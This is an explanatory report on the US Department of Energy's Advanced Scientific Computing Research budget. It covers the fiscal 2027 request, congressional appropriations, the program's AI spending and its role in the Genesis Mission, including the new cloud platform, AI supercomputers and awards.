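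The annual totals omit some money that Congress provides outside the annual spending bills. The 2022 Inflation Reduction Act gave ASCR's facilities a one-time $164 million, about 16% of the program's 2025 budget. Leaving it out would understate ASCR's funding over the period. But DOE could spend it over several years, so adding it all to 2022 would overstate that year's funding. The 2025 reconciliation law also provided such money for AI.

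The Office of Science's budget has grown more slowly. Its annual appropriation rose 25%, from $6,585 million in 2019 to $8,250 million in 2026, which is close to inflation over the same years. Since 2023 the appropriation has risen by less than 2%, so it has lost buying power.

ASCR has also had unusual support from the White House. In its fiscal 2018 request, the first Trump administration sought to increase funding for ASCR alone among the Office of Science's six main research programs. The second Trump administration's fiscal 2027 request would cut all six, but ASCR by the least. Fusion would lose 6%, the two physics programs about 9% each, and biological and environmental research 54%.

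### The 2027 request: 1%, 3% or 32%

Three descriptions of the 2027 request are accurate, although they give very different impressions:

- ASCR's total would fall from $1,116.3 million to $1,104.4 million, a cut of $11.9 million or 1%.
- Its research half would fall from $332.6 million to $322.6 million, a cut of $10.0 million or 3%.
- Applied mathematics and computer science together would fall from $160.9 million to $109.6 million, a cut of $51.2 million or 32%.

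Research would lose only $10.0 million in total because the other two research lines would gain $41.2 million, offsetting most of the $51.2 million cut. Computational Partnerships, which is mostly SciDAC, would get $19.6 million more, and Advanced Computing Technologies, which includes quantum computing, would get $21.6 million more. Facilities would lose $1.9 million overall, bringing ASCR's total cut to $11.9 million.

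Funding for Computational Partnerships fell by 10% in 2026, so part of the requested increase would make up for that loss. The request would still put funding 24% above its 2025 level.

The request looks even better when compared with 2025 instead of 2026. ASCR's total would rise by 6.6% and its research by 4%. But applied mathematics and computer science would still be 24% below their 2025 level, so their cut does not appear only because the 2026 budget was generous.

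Which percentage matters depends on the reader's needs. A scientist who only needs time on Frontier can largely ignore the 32%, because DOE plans to keep its current supercomputers at full operation through 2027. The 1% is not a reliable guide for a university mathematician seeking a grant for new algorithms. Together, the two shrinking budget lines would fall from 14% of ASCR's budget to 10%.

### The dispute over core research

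The Energy Sciences Coalition, which represents scientists, engineers and mathematicians in universities, industry and national laboratories, wants the government to spend more on core research. In a letter to the administration about the fiscal 2028 budget, the coalition made such research its top recommendation for the Office of Science, arguing that long-term federal investment had laid the foundation for American leadership in AI, quantum computing and fusion (Energy Sciences Coalition, 2026). The same reasoning counts against cutting mathematics and computer science in 2027 to pay for newer priorities.

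The coalition asked for at least $10 billion for the Office of Science, about $1.6 billion more than in 2026. The increase would include $400 million for foundational research and $600 million for national missions such as the Genesis Mission and quantum technologies. So the coalition wants the administration's priorities funded in addition to the older research. It also pointed out that the White House, in its own guidance for 2028, tells agencies to increase funding for computer science and mathematics.

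The coalition's members would receive much of this money, so they have an interest in a larger budget. But ASCR's history supports their argument about long-term research. The equation solver SuperLU, for example, was still widely used more than 20 years after its release. A cut to such work may do little visible harm for years, which makes the cut easy to propose and the damage hard to measure.

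DOE Office of Science officials attribute the decrease in research to "the transition of some efforts to the Department-wide AI initiative", which would mean that some of the work continues under another budget heading. They also explain the reductions by saying that consolidating several core research efforts allows more investment in supercomputing, quantum information science and AI.

The budget figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Up to $41.2 million of the $51.2 million could have moved to the two growing research lines, with the other $10 million going to the department-wide initiative. The figures would be the same if DOE had ended mathematics projects and started unrelated quantum ones. DOE's summary of the changes doesn't give the amount that each explanation accounts for. Researchers will be able to tell more from the next solicitations, particularly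 from whether DOE accepts proposals for general-purpose algorithms and software under the growing lines.

Moving work out of ASCR also carries a political risk. The administration requested $1.2 billion for the Office of AI and Quantum in 2027, but the House committee included no money for the office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). If the transferred research depends on that money, it could leave ASCR before it has secure funding elsewhere.

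### Where the 2027 budget stands

Congress has not yet passed a full-year budget for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The administration sent its request on 3 April. The House Appropriations Committee approved its energy and water bill on 20 May, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *House Appropriations Committee Passes FY2027 Dept of Energy Funding Bill*, and sent it to the full House two days later.

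The House bill would give ASCR $1,175 million, $59 million more than in 2026 and about $70 million more than the request. In committee, Representative Andrew Clyde, a Georgia Republican, proposed cutting the Office of Science to the president's figure. The committee rejected the amendment by voice vote after Chuck Fleischmann, the Republican who chairs the energy and water subcommittee, strongly opposed it. The American Public Power Association reported that the amendment would have cut $1.86 billion, but the House bill exceeds the request for the Office of Science by about $1.39 billion.

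The larger total wouldn't by itself restore funding for applied mathematics and computer science. Because ASCR is a single item in Congress's budget table, DOE could spend an increase on quantum computing or new machines unless Congress directs otherwise in the accompanying text. Reversing the whole $51.2 million cut would take nearly three-quarters of the difference between the House figure and the request.

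The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) posted the text of its energy and water bill much later, on 12 November. The accompanying explanatory statement is the document to check for the Senate's ASCR figure. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the Senate drafts proposed more money than the House's for other science agencies, with modest increases for the National Science Foundation and NASA's science programs. House appropriators had backed cuts of 20% and 17%, respectively.

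In the meantime, a continuing resolution funds the government until 11 December 2026. If ASCR spent evenly at its 2026 budget level, it would use about $220 million in the 72 days from 1 October. Agencies usually can't start new projects under a continuing resolution, so a long wait for full-year funding could delay new work even if ASCR has enough money for its existing activities.

Congress could finish the full-year bills by 11 December, pass another stopgap or let funding lapse. A stopgap for the whole year would probably leave ASCR near $1,116 million, a small cut after inflation. The House figure would be a 5% increase. The request looks like the least likely outcome, because Congress rejected most of the administration's cuts to science in 2026 and the House committee has done so again.

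A full-year law may not fully settle the matter. The advocacy group Stand Up for Science warns in its foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* that agencies need stronger language to stop the administration from delaying or redirecting their research money. Congress doesn't normally fix ASCR's separate budget lines, so the wording of the final explanatory statement could matter almost as much to the program as the total.

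## How far ASCR has moved towards AI

DOE counts about a tenth of ASCR's budget as AI spending, but that figure excludes most of the cost of the supercomputers that researchers use to train and run models. A fair judgment must therefore also consider what ASCR's researchers study, which machines the program is building and who decides how to use them.

### Spending

DOE adds up its AI spending in a "crosscut", a table that shows how much of each office's budget goes to one subject. The amounts below come from DOE's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

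| Fiscal year | ASCR's AI spending ($ million) | Share of ASCR's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 enacted | 89.9 | 8.7% |
| 2026 enacted | 117.0 | 10.5% |
| 2027 request | 119.5 | 10.8% |

Nearly all the growth in ASCR's AI spending came in 2026, when it rose by $27.1 million, or 30%. That was about a third of the $80.1 million that Congress added to the program's budget that year. The 2027 request would add only $2.5 million. AI spending in the rest of the Office of Science grew faster in 2026, by 39%.

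According to a footnote to the table, the label covers work to develop and improve AI, plus the administrative cost of buying and using commercial AI tools. The table gives a single figure for ASCR and doesn't split it between research and facilities. That figure is too small to include much of the cost of the big machines, because the two leadership facilities alone received $513 million in 2026, more than four times as much. So it probably excludes most of the cost of training a model on Frontier. The figure could also overstate ASCR's shift towards AI, because the table sets no threshold for how much AI a project must involve before DOE counts it.

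If all the ASCR money labelled as AI went to research, AI would make up 35% of the research half of its budget in 2026 and 37% in the 2027 request. The true share is probably lower, since some of the money likely supports AI hardware at the computing centers.

The annual figures also appear to omit money from the 2025 reconciliation law, which DOE used to start two AI projects in fiscal 2026, the American Science Cloud and the Transformational AI Models Consortium. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on DOE's plans, lists $40 million for the cloud and $30 million for the consortium in a package of awards from December 2025. Adding all $70 million to ASCR's 2026 figures would raise its AI spending to $187 million, or about 16% of the enlarged budget. This estimate is generous because it assigns both projects entirely to ASCR and may count some money twice. DOE's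 announcement, reproduced in insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025), attributed the package to both the reconciliation law and other DOE appropriations, so some of the money may already be in the crosscut.

### Research topics

ASCR was working on AI well before the Genesis Mission. In early 2018 it held a workshop on scientific machine learning, where participants called for models that incorporate known physics, that scientists can interpret and that give reliable results. In 2019 Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley held town halls on AI for science, and the resulting report argued for a large national program. A second laboratory report, in 2023, extended the argument to energy and national security and emphasized foundation models.

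The Transformational AI Models Consortium continues this work on a larger scale. Argonne received the $30 million for it, according to AIP. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), a March slide deck, shows teams working on data preparation, model evaluation, reasoning across different kinds of data, and AI agents that coordinate several steps of a task. Another team works on self-improving AI, which DOE presents as a central aim of the consortium. The teams write software that other groups can reuse, including Fusion-FM, which is building a foundation model for magnetic fusion, and MOAT, which applies AI to operating particle accelerators.

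The newer work would hand more of the research process to AI than the earlier work did. Much of the earlier work produced surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slow simulations. A surrogate replaces one calculation, and the scientist still chooses the question and the experiment. The newer plans include agents that would propose hypotheses, plan experiments and run them in robotic laboratories. ASCR's chapter of the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists robotics and quantum computing among the technologies the program wants to test.

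Topic lists are weaker evidence than spending, because officials can add AI to the description of almost any project. The 2027 request mentions AI under all four research activities, including the two it would cut. In its crosscut, DOE promises that ASCR will "expand" foundational research in applied mathematics, although the request would reduce that budget line by 22%.

#### Reliability and understanding

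Scientists who rely on a model's answer need to know how wrong it might be. A surrogate model trained on simulations of a reactor at normal temperatures may give a precise but wrong answer for an overheating one. Ordinary simulations have a similar problem, and ASCR has long funded uncertainty quantification, the mathematics of estimating the error in a computed result.

ASCR now applies this expertise to AI. Its applied mathematics program supports methods for understanding foundation models, and its computer science program covers software verification and testing. For 2027, DOE also plans to work on ways to benchmark and validate new AI capabilities. The consortium has one team for evaluating models and another for safety and security. IMPROVE, a project at Argonne with the National Cancer Institute, uses Aurora to evaluate models that predict which treatment will suit a patient's tumor.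 DOE started it partly because researchers had not tested such models well enough.

The funding for this work is much harder to establish, because DOE publishes no figure for AI reliability. Uncertainty quantification shares the applied mathematics budget line with equation solvers, optimization and several other subjects, and some uncertainty quantification work concerns simulations without AI. The consortium's evaluation and safety teams must share its $30 million award with all the other teams, so $30 million is an upper limit on what they receive from it. Judging whether ASCR spends enough on making AI dependable would require going through its awards one by one.

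### Machines

ASCR's largest computers are poor evidence of a move towards AI, because their GPUs are used for both simulation and machine learning. DOE calls Aurora its most AI-capable system, but Argonne's supercomputers also simulate the flow of billions of oxygen molecules around a hypersonic vehicle. The next machines, Doudna and Discovery, will also be used for both.

Testbeds are small systems on which researchers can try new hardware before a center buys a large machine. Argonne runs one for AI, and the 2027 request would support others for robotics and for chips that imitate neurons. Researchers compete for access through merit review, as they do for the supercomputers.

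#### The American Science Cloud

DOE intends the American Science Cloud (AmSC) to join its computers, data, AI models and laboratory instruments into one system. A scientist who wants to train a model at one laboratory on data from another may now have to deal with separate accounts, file formats and rules. Under DOE's design, the scientist would find the dataset and a suitable model in shared catalogs, adapt the model to the data, and run it on a DOE machine or a commercial cloud. AI agents could carry out some of these steps.

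ASCR supplies much of the foundation. Five of the 17 initial infrastructure partners listed in the March slides are ASCR's: its three computing centers, ESnet and the planned High Performance Data Facility. ASCR's Integrated Research Infrastructure program provides the common rules and services that let work pass between them. For example, an experimenter at an X-ray source could send measurements to a supercomputer and get an analysis back in time to adjust the experiment. The program's own budget line is small, but the centers also spend part of their budgets on this work.

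The AmSC is part of the American Science and Security Platform, a larger system that the Genesis Mission is building with teams from DOE's nuclear weapons and applied energy laboratories. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that DOE has unveiled the platform. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, told Wilkinson that preparing existing datasets for AI would still take "a huge amount of effort".

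#### Lux, Equinox and Solstice

DOE is also adding three AI supercomputers through partnerships with companies. The table combines DOE's slides with Lockwood's notes.

| Machine | Laboratory | Partners named by DOE | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD | About 10,000 AMD GPUs |
| Equinox | Argonne | Oracle and Nvidia | About 10,000 Nvidia GPUs |
| Solstice | Argonne | Oracle and Nvidia | Nvidia GPUs |

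The Office of AI and Quantum (AIQ), rather than ASCR, is responsible for the supercomputing partnerships, but it relies on ASCR's facilities to deploy and manage the computers. ASCR therefore supplies much of the expertise.

DOE describes the arrangements as public-private partnerships, and its budget request doesn't show how much each side pays for each machine. The request for AIQ included money for several new AI supercomputers and for running such machines at the laboratories. If Congress doesn't provide that money, DOE will have to fund the operating costs from elsewhere or ask its partners to pay more.

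DOE's March timeline includes an operating period for all three computers, but that doesn't mean any of them has opened to users. Lockwood's notes describe them as future deployments. It makes sense for researchers who need time soon to plan around the established machines, since the 2026–27 ALCC competition offered no time on the new ones.

### Control over the Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. Gil directs the mission, which aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. In July 2026 the White House extended it to more than 15 federal agencies (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). According to Wilkinson, companies have committed a further $2.5 billion in forms such as computer time and access to models.

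Gil oversees both AIQ and the Office of Science. AIQ coordinates the mission across government, the laboratories and industry, and controls the new computing partnerships and some quantum investments. ASCR helps lead the design and delivery of the platform. In practice the two roles overlap, because Hal Finkel, ASCR's head, also leads key parts of the mission, as AIP reported in April. This gives ASCR influence over technical decisions but not control of AIQ's budget.

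The 2027 request sought $1,200 million for the AIQ office, about $96 million more than for the whole of ASCR and ten times ASCR's labelled AI spending. DOE's AI crosscut would rise from $889 million to $1,969 million. Without AIQ, it would fall to $769 million, mostly because of cuts in the nuclear weapons agency and in DOE's office for critical minerals and energy innovation.

Appropriators in both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion. The Senate draft would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices, Wilkinson reports. Congress has not yet passed a full-year budget, so it is unknown how large AIQ will be. For now, the mission depends heavily on programs that already had money and staff, including ASCR.

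#### The awards

Genesis also affects how researchers get grants. On 17 March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) invited applications for $293 million in awards. The call covered more than 20 problems, from fusion to new quantum algorithms, and its topics included ASCR interests such as scientific reasoning by AI and the translation of old supercomputer codes. Teams with small awards must measure whether AI improves their research enough to justify a large one.

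According to Lockwood, applicants effectively had to include a company, which had to make a legally binding commitment. Earlier DOE competitions had asked only for letters of support. He thinks it is unclear what companies gain by taking part.

DOE selected 278 projects in July. AIP reported that they would receive more than $250 million from DOE's budget and that members of the mission's consortium had pledged more than $800 million. In October DOE added 12 large projects and six small ones, and its announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), put the first-year total at 297. Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) reported that the large projects won $159 million, or about $13 million each. DOE announced another $96 million for early-career researchers at the same time.

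#### Whether Genesis took money from other research

Some scientists believe DOE is paying for these awards out of existing research budgets. In March, physicists told Adrian Cho of *Science* that they expected Genesis to squeeze their programs, according to an extract that eppur_se_muova (2026) posted on a discussion forum. Lockwood's understanding is that DOE took the $293 million from its program offices' research budgets, relabelled it as Genesis money and made researchers compete for it again, though he cites no budget document for this.

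In an interview one year into the mission, Gil "pushed back" on reports that his office was diverting research funds (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). He had told Congress in December 2025 that the new offices would complement basic research. He also told Wilkinson that a lack of funding was limiting the mission and that he had spent months making the case to Congress for more.

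The two sides may partly mean different things by "diversion". DOE could leave money in the same program but reserve it for AI proposals. No program's budget would shrink, but a physicist whose work doesn't use AI would have less money to apply for. There is good evidence that DOE has at least drawn on existing funds. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* reports that most Genesis money comes from DOE's regular appropriations. The awards DOE announced under the Genesis name in December 2025 also included money for SciDAC, which is far older than the mission.

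Wider budget trends are harder to attribute to Genesis. The Energy Sciences Coalition told appropriators in a letter posted by AAU, an association of research universities, that core research funding had fallen by 8.4% in two years, but part of that period came before the mission existed. ASCR's own research budget rose by 7% in 2026, so the program as a whole did not lose funding, although individual mathematicians and computer scientists may have.

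Under the administration's plan for 2027, funding for all the offices under Gil would rise by only $116 million, to $8.38 billion, according to the House Science Committee. Since AIQ would receive $1.2 billion of new money, the other offices would together lose about $1.1 billion. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, objected to this kind of trade-off in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, arguing that Genesis should be part of a larger federal research portfolio and not a substitute for other agencies' work.

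Award records could settle much of the argument about 2026. If Lockwood is right, DOE's programs should have made fewer ordinary grants that year, and the shortfall should roughly match what they contributed to the Genesis call. Even part of a $293 million shift should be detectable against the $500 million planned for that year's general solicitation.
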